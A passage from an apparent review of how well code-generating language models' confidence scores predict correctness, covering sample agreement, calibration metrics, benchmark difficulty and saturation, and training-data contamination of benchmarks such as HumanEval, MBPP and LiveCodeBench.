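The raw share of samples in the largest cluster is likely to be badly calibrated in both directions. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and its errors scatter widely. The largest cluster then has a share of 0.6 but is certain to be correct, so the share is too low. When the errors coincide, as they often seem to on MBPP, the share is too high.

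The share also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. For GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement revealed 54% of faulty problems at a temperature of 0.2 and 81% at 1.0. To convert agreement into a probability, a team would need to keep the temperature and number of samples constant and fit a curve to past outcomes, as with any other score.

### Tasks with several valid outputs

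Comparing outputs is unreliable when a task accepts more than one answer. If a problem allows any ordering of a list, two correct programs can return different orders and end up in different clusters. Valentin and colleagues' inequality also fails for these tasks, because a disagreement doesn't prove that at least one program is wrong.

Wei and colleagues limit their method to tasks with one right behaviour. Ravuri treats tasks with more than one as out of scope, and the 36.8% and 15.6% above exclude seven such problems from LiveCodeBench, although the benchmark was meant to leave them out. With the seven included, the system could answer only 31.1% of the problems at the 2% error rate.

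Some tasks need only a simple fix, such as sorting both lists before comparing them. Ravuri suggests that a suitable test of equivalence could extend the method, but someone has to write that test for each kind of task. The problem may be worse on BigCodeBench, where programs draw plots and generate random data. Two correct programs that pick random employee ages would rarely return the same numbers unless both set the same random seed. None of the five studies used BigCodeBench, so the evidence for agreement comes mostly from small functions and contest problems.

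### The cost of many samples

Generating 100 programs takes about 100 times as much computation as generating one. In Ren and colleagues' timings, writing the programs took 93% of the total time and running them about 0.1%. The model therefore accounts for almost all of the time, and adding test inputs increases it very little.

Sampling fewer programs often works nearly as well. Code-MUE's AUROC was 0.782 with 100 programs and 0.765 with 25, but it fell to 0.635 with five. Functional entropy needs fewer programs. In most settings, its AUROC with five extra programs was within 0.01 to 0.02 of its AUROC with ten. With GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, one answer cost $0.004, ten more cost $0.036, and judging them added $0.002 to $0.010. Even this cheaper method therefore makes an answer more than ten times as expensive when it uses all ten extra programs.

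Valentin and colleagues found that sampling two GPT-4o programs per problem revealed 40% of the faulty problems on MBPP. Sampling ten revealed 72% and cost $8.81 across the benchmark, while sampling 50 revealed 81% and cost $43.95.

Agreement can also reduce computation by helping identify when a smaller model is good enough. Wei and colleagues had two smaller models write ten programs per LiveCodeBench problem and repair them using the problem's public tests. If enough programs passed those tests and behaved alike, the system returned one of them. Otherwise, it passed the problem to the much larger Qwen3-Coder-485B. The system solved 86.1% of the problems and used 65% less computation than having the large model write and repair 20 programs for every problem, which solved 87.7%. It answered 70% of the problems without the large model, and 92% of those answers were correct.

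## How far difficulty and benchmark choice set the result

In Rathnasuriya and Yang's study, the Brier score of OpenCoder's average token probability is 0.250 on MBPP+ and 0.666 on BigCodeBench. Almost all of the difference comes from the pass rate, which falls from 71.2% to 23.8% while the model's confidence hardly changes. The higher score is therefore little evidence that the model is worse at judging its own code on BigCodeBench. The mean confidence and the pass rate are enough to reproduce many published calibration figures.

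### What a constant confidence would score

Suppose a model gives every program the same confidence c, and a share a of the programs pass. All the programs fall into one group, so

ECE = |c − a|

Each pass has a squared error of (1 − c)² and each fail has one of c², so

Brier = a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Stating the pass rate a every time gives a Brier score of a(1 − a), and stating c every time instead adds (c − a)². The skill score is therefore −(c − a)² / (a(1 − a)), which can't be above zero.

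Real confidence scores vary, but average token probability varies so little that the formula still works. The table compares the formula's predictions with the Brier scores that Rathnasuriya and Yang report.

| | Mean confidence | Pass rate | Brier, formula | Brier, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 0.922 | 46.0% | 0.461 | 0.459 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.942 | 66.1% | 0.303 | 0.300 |
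| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 0.923 | 71.2% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.894 | 65.9% | 0.280 | 0.273 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 0.955 | 6.5% | 0.852 | 0.856 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.910 | 20.6% | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| OpenCoder, BigCodeBench | 0.934 | 23.8% | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.918 | 8.2% | 0.774 | 0.781 |

The formula is within 0.01 of the reported score in all eight rows. An exact version has two more terms:

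Brier = (mean confidence − a)² + a(1 − a) + variance of confidence − 2a(1 − a) × gap

The gap is a model's mean confidence in passing programs minus its mean confidence in failing ones. It is the only part of the Brier score that improves when the model distinguishes the two. Qwen2.5-Coder has the largest gap on MBPP+, at 0.020. This lowers its Brier score by 0.009, and the variance of its confidence adds back 0.002, which gives the reported 0.273. On BigCodeBench its gap is negative, which raises the score.

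Raw skill scores have the same problem. OpenCoder's score falls from −0.22 on MBPP+ to −2.67 on BigCodeBench, and the formula gives the same two numbers. After Platt scaling, which removes the mismatch between mean confidence and pass rate, the score is zero on both benchmarks, so the model's confidence was equally uninformative on each.

### Underconfident and overconfident at once

Total probability is also nearly constant, but the constant is near zero for all but very short code. When c is zero, the formula gives an ECE equal to the pass rate. Spiess and colleagues' results for whole functions, shown in the table, come very close to this.

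| | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-3.5, MBPP | Codex, HumanEval | Codex, MBPP | CodeGen2, HumanEval | CodeGen2, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 65% | 72% | 47% | 62% | 23% | 29% |
| ECE, total probability | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| ECE, average token probability | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

GPT-3.5 is the worst calibrated of the three models and CodeGen2 the best when confidence is measured by total probability, but the order reverses with average token probability. On the same MBPP programs, GPT-3.5 is underconfident by about 71 points according to total probability and overconfident by about 14 according to average token probability.

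The two errors in each column add up to between 0.79 and 0.90. The formula gives a nearly constant sum if total probability is near 0 and average token probability is near a constant c, because the errors are then about a and c − a, where a is the pass rate, and these add up to c. Two columns of calibration results therefore contain little more than the pass rate and a typical token probability.

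The formula works less well for short outputs. On single lines of code, total probability has an ECE of about 0.15 for all three models, roughly half their pass rates of 29% to 33%. A line has fewer token probabilities to multiply, so their product isn't always close to zero.

Calling a model overconfident makes little sense without naming the measure and the benchmark. The same is true of calling a weaker model worse calibrated, because a weaker model has a lower pass rate by definition.

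### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have long known that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found the same hard-easy effect in 11 language models, on tasks that did not involve code (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). Across all tasks, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

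The simplest explanation is that as problems get harder, confidence drops less than accuracy, so overconfidence grows. The constant-confidence formula describes the extreme case, in which confidence doesn't change at all.

Michael and colleagues built a test with adjustable difficulty to measure how models' confidence responds to it. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%.

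Michael and colleagues then measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty, expressed as a slope. A slope of 0 means confidence fully tracks difficulty, and a slope of about 1 means it doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had a slope of 0.996. The average slope was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

A similar calculation is possible for code. OpenCoder's pass rate is 47 points lower on BigCodeBench than on MBPP+, and its overconfidence is 48 points higher, a slope of about 1.02. This compares only two benchmarks and uses token probabilities, whereas Michael and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence. But it is consistent with the idea that average token probability carries almost no information about how hard a benchmark is.

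*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about code in 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were overconfident, while stronger ones such as GPT-4o were better calibrated or even underconfident. The same arithmetic could produce this pattern if all the models state roughly similar confidence and differ mainly in how often they are right, so the result need not mean that weaker models are especially poor at judging their own answers.

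### The same model on different benchmarks

Comparing benchmarks fairly requires a measure that doesn't simply follow the pass rate, such as AUROC or skill after rescaling. Both measures still vary a lot between benchmarks.

Campos and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder with Platt scaling had a skill score of 0.377 on LiveCodeBench, 0.160 on McEval and 0.064 on MultiPL-E. The scores for gpt-oss-20B fall in the same order. Rescaled token probabilities would therefore look quite informative if tested only on LiveCodeBench, but nearly useless if tested only on MultiPL-E.

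Replies that contain no code explain part of why Qwen3-Coder's skill is higher on LiveCodeBench than on MultiPL-E. When Campos and colleagues remove these replies, its LiveCodeBench skill falls from 0.383 to 0.278 with histogram binning, which performs about as well as Platt scaling here. That is still about four times its skill of 0.066 on MultiPL-E.

Programming languages probably explain more of the gap, because a single curve has to fit all the languages in MultiPL-E but only Python in LiveCodeBench. With a fixed correction for each group of programs, Qwen3-Coder's skill is 0.304 on MultiPL-E and 0.425 on LiveCodeBench (excluding missing answers), so the ratio between them falls from four to about 1.4.

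Selecting programs by confidence can help on one benchmark and do harm on another. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's most confident tenth of programs passed more often than its programs overall. On BigCodeBench, Rathnasuriya and Yang found that none of the most confident tenth passed, for either CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder. None of CodeLlama's most confident quarter passed either, though about 19 of those 285 programs should have passed if confidence were unrelated to correctness. A threshold chosen on MBPP+ would therefore have selected failing programs on BigCodeBench. However, the models' overall pass rates on BigCodeBench, 6.5% and 8.2%, are low enough to raise doubts about how the tests were run.

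The best method also depends on the benchmark. For Qwen3-14B, *Code Is More Than Text* reports that uncertainty at the five least certain points was the best single signal on the easier APPS problems. On HumanEval and MBPP, a signal based on generated tests did best, with AUROCs of 0.822 and 0.730. A weighted average of three signals beat each signal alone on all four problem sets, with a mean AUROC of 0.800. Combining signals gives some protection against choosing the wrong one, but the weights come from the same kind of benchmark problems.

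No benchmark is consistently easy to predict success on. Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.858 for Qwen2.5-7B on MBPP but only 0.638 on HumanEval. In another study, token uncertainty for Qwen3-14B did much worse on MBPP than on HumanEval. The two studies use different signals and define success differently, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, results from one benchmark are not enough to support general claims about a model's self-knowledge.

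### Why a mix of easy and hard problems helps

LiveCodeBench combines beginner problems with ones that most of the models in these studies fail to solve. A confidence score that tracks only problem difficulty can do very well on such a mixture.

In a hypothetical benchmark, a model solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 20 of 100 hard ones. It states a confidence of 0.9 for every easy problem and 0.2 for every hard one. Within each set all the confidences are tied, so AUROC is 0.5 and skill is 0. On all 200 problems together, ECE is 0, AUROC is 0.85 and skill is 0.49. These would be among the best results in the literature, even though the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either set.

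*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) reports results by difficulty on all 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. It estimates uncertainty by sampling ten programs for each problem and comparing the first with the rest. Programs that behave the same way are grouped together. For each group that doesn't contain the first program, the group's share of the ten programs is multiplied by how much its outputs differ from the first program's, and the results are added up. If eight of the ten programs disagree with the first on every input, the uncertainty is 0.8. If two disagree with it on a tenth of the inputs, the uncertainty is 0.02.

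The table shows the AUROC of this score.

| | Pass rate, all problems | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.829 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.825 | 0.482 | 0.733 | 0.839 |

In the first two rows, an older confidence method that He and colleagues used as a baseline has the same AUROC for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini at every level, to three decimal places. Models with such different pass rates are very unlikely to match this closely by coincidence, so it is safer to treat the two rows as one result.

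For the first three models, AUROC is modestly higher on the whole benchmark than at any single difficulty level. GPT-4o-mini's three levels average 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the whole benchmark, and Gemini's average 0.74, compared with 0.81. Mixing difficulties therefore inflates the overall AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but most of the ability to separate correct from incorrect code remains within each level.

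Weaker signals depend more on the mix of difficulty levels. For example, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.639 for Gemini on the whole benchmark, but its average over the three difficulty levels is 0.57. This cuts its margin over random guessing (0.5) by about half.

Splitting by difficulty also helps explain differences between benchmarks. With the same method and GPT-4o-mini, AUROC is 0.752 on MBPP and 0.844 on LiveCodeBench. Using the average AUROC across LiveCodeBench's difficulty levels, 0.79, removes a little over half of that gap. Difficulty can't explain everything, since BigCodeBench is harder than MBPP but its AUROC is only 0.668. Many BigCodeBench tasks allow several valid outputs, so He and colleagues had to group programs by whether they met conditions in the specification.

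An earlier experiment also suggests that an uncertainty signal can hold within each difficulty level. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, sampled five programs from a version of GPT-3.5 for each of 831 LiveCodeBench problems. They grouped equivalent programs using symbolic execution, which analyses a program's paths for whole classes of inputs at once. The model's top answers passed an average of 47% of the tests on easy problems, 25% on medium ones and 18% on hard ones. The correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests passed stayed near −0.5 at all three levels. The correlation for the model's own probability was 0.17 on easy problems, 0.11 on medium ones and 0.09 on hard ones, and was statistically significant only on the easy problems.

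Difficulty still varies within the broad labels easy, medium and hard, so even the figures for a single level may partly reflect differences in difficulty. A stricter test would compare passing and failing programs for the same problem.

One study suggests that the correctness of code is hardest to judge on problems of medium difficulty. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) trained a classifier on models' hidden states and had the models sort HumanEval's problems into five levels of difficulty. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.75 on easy problems, 25% higher than on medium ones, and it did better on hard problems than on medium ones. F1 combines the share of programs the classifier approves that are correct with the share of all correct programs that it approves.

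The paper attributes this pattern to a model's confidence being clearer at the extremes of difficulty. But the pass rate could produce much of the pattern even if confidence played no part. A checker that approves every program has an F1 of 0.75 when 60% of the programs are correct. Such a checker benefits less from the pass rate on medium problems, where passes and failures are more evenly mixed.

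### How small benchmarks create calibration error

The chance error that makes ECE unreliable on HumanEval affects larger benchmarks too, and its size is easy to estimate. If a group has n programs and the true pass rate is p, the average gap from chance alone is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For N programs spread evenly over ten groups, averaging this expression gives a convenient rule:

expected ECE ≈ 1 / √N

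A perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.08 on HumanEval's 164 problems, 0.05 on the 378 in MBPP+, and 0.03 on LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench.

This penalizes informative scores. If every program has the same confidence, all the data falls into one group. A model that passes 70% of problems in the long run and always states 0.7 has an expected ECE of about 0.03 on a set the size of HumanEval. The perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences has an ECE of 0.08, so ECE ranks it below the constant model, even though its skill score is 0.33 and the constant model's is roughly zero.

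The rescaled results of Spiess and colleagues are close to these limits. The ECEs they report after Platt scaling are 0.07 to 0.11 on HumanEval, where the rule gives 0.08; 0.04 to 0.06 on MBPP, where it gives 0.03; and 0.02 to 0.04 on the 1,988 line completions, where it gives 0.02. The true limits are somewhat lower because rescaled scores seldom fill all ten groups, but much of the apparent improvement from HumanEval to line completion could still come from having twelve times as much data. Spiess and colleagues recommend larger datasets and bootstrapping, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data to show how much the result varies.

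Ten programs sampled for the same problem are closer to one observation than to ten if they pass or fail together. When Rathnasuriya and Yang drew 50 programs for each MBPP+ problem, most problems were either reliably solved or persistently unsolved. The 10,550 answers that each model gave on LiveCodeBench in the study by Campos and colleagues, ten per problem, may therefore be little more useful for estimating calibration than 1,055 answers, one per problem.

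### What near-perfect pass rates do to the measures

The best current models rarely fail on problems of this kind, so there are few failures to predict. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of their code, includes 99 LeetCode problems that each model attempts in seven programming languages. The table shows the share of solutions accepted for five of its 13 models.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
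|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99% | 94% | 73% |

Eleven of the 13 models have at least 90% of their solutions to hard problems accepted. LiveCodeBench is still slightly less saturated. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 90.5% on the Vals AI leaderboard would mean about 100 failures on a set of 1,055 problems.

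A model can appear to become well calibrated as pass rates rise, even if its confidence stays the same and is uninformative. The table shows the constant-confidence formula applied to a model that always states 0.92.

| Pass rate | ECE | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.678 | −3.24 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.426 | −0.71 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.258 | −0.23 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.090 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 0.07 | 0.015 | −0.49 |

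As the pass rate rises from 20% to 90%, ECE falls from 0.72 to 0.02, although the model's confidence gets no better at distinguishing working programs from faulty ones. Near 99%, the Brier score is the best in the table, but the skill score is well below zero because always stating a confidence of 0.99 would have given an even better Brier score.

Skill also becomes unstable when a model fails very few problems. A model that states 0.95 confidence on every HumanEval problem would have a skill of −0.03 with four failures out of 164, −0.12 with two, and −0.32 with one. A single faulty test could move the score from −0.12 to −0.32.

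AUROC doesn't depend directly on the pass rate, but a reliable estimate requires enough failures. With only ten failures and many passes, a confidence signal unrelated to correctness will typically score about 0.09 above or below 0.5 by chance. Reducing this chance error to 0.03 takes about 100 failures, which means 10,000 programs from a model that passes 99% of the time. GPT-6 Astra failed only two or three of its 231 attempts at hard problems in *PerfArena*.

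When a model fails only a few problems, those failures may also be unusual. Claude Opus 4.5 passes 95.3% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems, and the agreement score's AUROC drops from 0.73 on medium problems to 0.482 on easy ones. The other four methods that He et al. tested also fall below 0.5 on the easy problems. He et al. attribute the drop to the small number of failures. But if about a third of the problems are easy, Claude failed around 16 of them, and chance would typically move AUROC by about 0.07, which is too little to explain the drop.

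A more likely explanation is that a strong model makes few careless errors on easy problems. Its remaining failures may come from problems that it misreads the same way every time or problems with wrong tests, and in both cases sampled programs would agree with each other. The failures in *PerfArena* also cluster by topic. Every model has its lowest acceptance rate on number theory, with one tie, and that rate ranges from 24% for GPT-5.4 mini to 90% for GPT-6 Astra. There are only three number theory problems, so a confidence score could look good or bad on the whole set depending on how it handles them.

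## Whether models have seen the problems before

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, solutions included, so they may be in any web data used to train models since then. Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data, tends to raise the pass rate. Because calibration compares confidence with the pass rate, contamination can make a model look better or worse calibrated than it would be on new problems.

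### Searching the training data

Most AI companies don't disclose their training data, so studies of whether models have seen benchmark problems rely on open models whose data anyone can search. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the code in two public collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems and MBPP's 500 test problems.

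They slid a window the length of each solution along every file and scored similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They then ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses that compares the structure of code and ignores variable names. They kept the higher of the two scores and counted a solution as seen if it scored a perfect 100.

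The text and structure scores detect different kinds of copies. For example, the Stack contains a copy of one MBPP solution with most of its lines commented out, which scored 91 for text and 0 for structure. A match for another solution uses different names and scored 79 for text and 93 for structure.

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) checked 83 software benchmarks against the training data of StarCoder, an open code model trained on part of the Stack. An automated tool flagged likely duplicates, and experienced programmers then checked each one. The table shows the share of each benchmark that the two studies found in training data.

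| Search | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, compared with parts of files | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| The Stack, compared with parts of files | 20.8% | 18.9% |
| StarCoder's data from the Stack, compared with whole files | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The last two rows cover mostly the same code, but the MBPP figures differ by a factor of about 50. Much of the difference probably comes from the unit of comparison. A five-line solution inside a 300-line file is easy to find with a sliding window, but it has little in common with the file as a whole. The higher figures also include some false matches. One MBPP solution counts the positive numbers in a list, and its "perfect" match in the Stack counts the numbers that are zero or below.

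*MHPP* (2024) gives a third, far higher estimate, using another detection tool that flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test problems. A contamination rate therefore means little without the researchers' definition of a match.

Zhou and colleagues found no problems from LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench in The Stack, which contains code from 2015 to 2022. Both benchmarks came later, so this is no evidence that newer models haven't seen them.

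### Accuracy on seen and unseen problems

StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions it had seen and 33.8% of the rest. On HumanEval, it solved 64.5% of the 31 seen problems and 22.6% of the others.

The gap could also arise without memorization, because simple functions are both easier to write and more likely to appear in training data. Riddell and colleagues tested this by giving the MBPP problems to CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which contains only two of the 104 solutions. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of all MBPP problems. The 104 problems therefore don't seem to be easier, and exposure is the more likely cause of StarCoderBase's advantage.

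The same check is inconclusive for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile are also in the Stack. Both collections may contain solutions to mostly the easier problems.

Exposure doesn't guarantee success either. StarCoderBase failed some MBPP problems even though its training data contained ten or more similar solutions to each. One problem was to compute n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on, but the model added up every integer below n. Having seen the code helps little if the model doesn't connect it with the problem's wording.

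Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. StarCoderBase beat Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, by 23.8 percentage points on MBPP. After Riddell and colleagues removed every problem with a close match in each model's training data, the lead shrank to 13.9 points.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of leakage on APPS, where a 7-billion-parameter StarCoder model solved 4.4% of the leaked problems and 0.9% of the others. The 4.9-fold advantage they report depends on only a few solved problems, because they found just 108 leaked ones. They also report that 10.8% of APPS leaked, although 108 out of 10,000 problems is about 1%.

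### New problems in the old style

Another approach is to write new problems and see whether scores fall. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues at the AI company Cohere did this in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), which also describes three ways a benchmark can influence a model.

Benchmark problems can leak most directly by being copied into a model's training data. A search of GitHub for HumanEval's prompts found every prompt at least 43 times. Problems can also leak through synthetic data, since exercises and solutions written by another model may closely resemble them. Finally, developers may choose between versions of a model by their HumanEval scores, which favours versions that happen to suit HumanEval.

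Their new benchmark, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), has 161 problems in the style of HumanEval. The table shows the pass rates of six of the 28 models they tested.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 70% | 37% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 64% | 34% |
| Command R+ | 65% | 61% | 22% |

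All 28 models did worse on LBPP, but contamination isn't the only possible reason. The annotators had to write problems that a strong Cohere model couldn't solve, so LBPP is harder by design.

Changes in ranking are somewhat better evidence. Mistral Large fell from first place on HumanEval to fifth on LBPP, and Claude 3 Haiku fell from eighth to fourteenth. However, each LBPP score has a chance error of about four points, and some models may be better at hard problems.

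A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence because it changes only the training data. When Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset, to the training of Cohere's Command R, the model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP but didn't change on LBPP. Many evol-instruct prompts closely resemble HumanEval's, so the model seems to have improved at HumanEval's kind of problem without getting better at programming in general.

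Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared HumanEval+ with the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-tuned coding model passed 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Most models with such large gaps were fine-tuned versions of open models, while base models and commercial models tended to have similar scores on both.

### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

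Researchers can use LiveCodeBench's contest dates to test for contamination without seeing a model's training data. If the model's pass rate drops sharply on problems published after its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), it may have seen the earlier ones. When a developer doesn't publish a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model had the largest drop in pass rate, from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to almost zero on those from September 2023. The instruction-tuned version's pass rate also dropped sharply on problems published after August, just before its release. GPT-4o's pass rate fell on LeetCode problems published from November 2023, its official cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, passed 36.5% of the problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

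Greater difficulty doesn't seem to explain the worse results on later problems. If the later problems were harder, other models should have done worse on them too, but Jain and colleagues found no drastic change over time for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large or the Claude 3 models. GPT-4 Turbo is the most useful comparison because all the problems date from after its April 2023 cutoff, so its steady results suggest that difficulty didn't change much.

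Chance is also unlikely to explain DeepSeek's drop. LiveCodeBench has about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so few that a monthly pass rate could move by 10 or 15 points at random, but not from 60% to nearly zero. Codestral's drop of eight points is much weaker evidence, since a modest change in difficulty could explain it.

The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems. Results on AtCoder problems were fairly stable for all models, with the possible exception of May and June 2023. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found in StarCoder's training data, where many of the duplicates came from GitHub collections of LeetCode solutions. A single figure for LiveCodeBench can therefore hide contamination that affects only some of its problems.

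A problem's date can't rule out every kind of contamination. A new contest problem may be a variation on an old one, and a model that has seen the old solution may have an advantage.

### Are LiveCodeBench's problems still new?

The contest sites have kept publishing problems, but the "latest" version of LiveCodeBench in EvalScope has only the 1,055 problems of the sixth release, which ends in April 2025. A model whose training data runs past that date may have seen all of them, and the official release has no problems from after the model's training cutoff to compare them with.

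Campos and colleagues argue that contamination is a limited risk in their calibration study because most of the problems in LiveCodeBench and McEval came out after their models' training cutoffs. They don't list the cutoff dates, but for this to be true of LiveCodeBench, the cutoffs would have to fall around the end of May 2024 or earlier. Of the 1,055 problems in the benchmark's sixth release, 544 (52%) came out after that month.

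The statement therefore holds for LiveCodeBench only if a model's cutoff was around May 2024 or earlier. The majority is only 16 problems, so a cutoff a month later would make the statement false. For models with no published cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the release date instead. Under that rule, none of the problems count as new for such a model if it was released after April 2025. The study's third benchmark, MultiPL-E, has an even greater risk of contamination because it consists of translated HumanEval problems.

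### Recall of fixes in SWE-bench Verified

More direct evidence of memorization comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix a real issue in an open-source Python project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorized details. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to vary its questions, and a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

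All three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini gave the new line of code and its location when the prompt identified the task only by its ID number. This shows that contamination occurred, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, so it's unclear how much contamination raised the scores.

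GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone because their tests were faulty. One test required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions didn't mention. The model's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. A model with this kind of knowledge can pass tests that an equally capable model without it would fail.

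OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, which it recommended instead. It later withdrew that recommendation because many of the tasks were faulty. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro in footnotes to their own results.

### What exposure could do to calibration

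Suppose a model gives every program a confidence of 0.92, but passes 75% of the problems it has seen and 45% of new ones. A researcher who tested it only on problems it had seen would fit a correction that lowers 0.92 to 0.75. The table shows the result of applying that correction to new problems.

| | Seen problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 75% | 45% |
| ECE, raw confidence of 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
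| Skill, raw confidence of 0.92 | −0.15 | −0.89 |
| ECE, corrected confidence of 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Skill, corrected confidence of 0.75 | 0 | −0.36 |

The correction looks perfect on the seen problems but overstates the chance of success on new ones by 0.30. That is still better than using the raw confidence, but a team might trust the corrected number too much because it tested so well on the seen problems.

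The error is smaller if only part of the benchmark has leaked. If the model has seen 20% of the problems, its overall pass rate is 51%, and correcting its confidence to 0.51 overstates its success rate on new problems by 0.06. In general, the error is the share of seen problems multiplied by the difference between the pass rates on seen and new problems.

StarCoderBase's overall pass rate on MBPP was 41.6%, so always stating a confidence of 0.416 would overstate its success on unseen problems by about 0.08. That error is modest compared with the raw overconfidence common in code models, but it could be larger for a model that has seen more of the benchmark.

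Contamination can also make confidence look better at ranking programs. Suppose a model has seen half the problems in a benchmark, with the same pass rates of 75% on seen problems and 45% on new ones. It states a confidence of 0.95 for every seen problem and 0.85 for every new one. AUROC is 0.5 within each half but 0.66 for the whole benchmark, which is within the range of the best results that Rathnasuriya and Yang found for small models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A mix of easy and hard problems can raise AUROC in the same way. On entirely new problems, the AUROC would fall back to 0.5.

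Calibration would not get worse on new problems if confidence fell as much as the pass rate. In the first example, a model that lowered its confidence from 0.92 to 0.62 on new problems would have a gap of 0.17 on both sets. The effect of contamination therefore depends on whether a model is less confident on new problems.

### Why memorized answers agree

Sampling several programs normally produces some variety because each token is chosen at random. If each token in a particular 100-token program has a probability of 0.95, the chance of sampling that exact program is about 0.006. Memorization pushes the probabilities of a memorized program's tokens towards 1. At 0.999 per token, the chance rises to about 0.90, so about 90% of samples are the same program and give the same outputs.

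Agreement methods assign high confidence when a model's samples repeat a memorized solution, even if that solution contains a bug or belongs to a similar problem with a different requirement. Agreement between differently written programs, by contrast, suggests that the model reached the same behaviour in several ways.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, detect contamination by measuring how often a model repeats nearly the same answer. Their method takes the answer the model gives with randomness turned off, then calculates the share of randomly sampled answers that differ from it by no more than 5% of the length of the longest sample, a length they cap at 100 tokens. The method classifies a problem as leaked if that share is above 1%, so one near-copy among 50 samples is enough.

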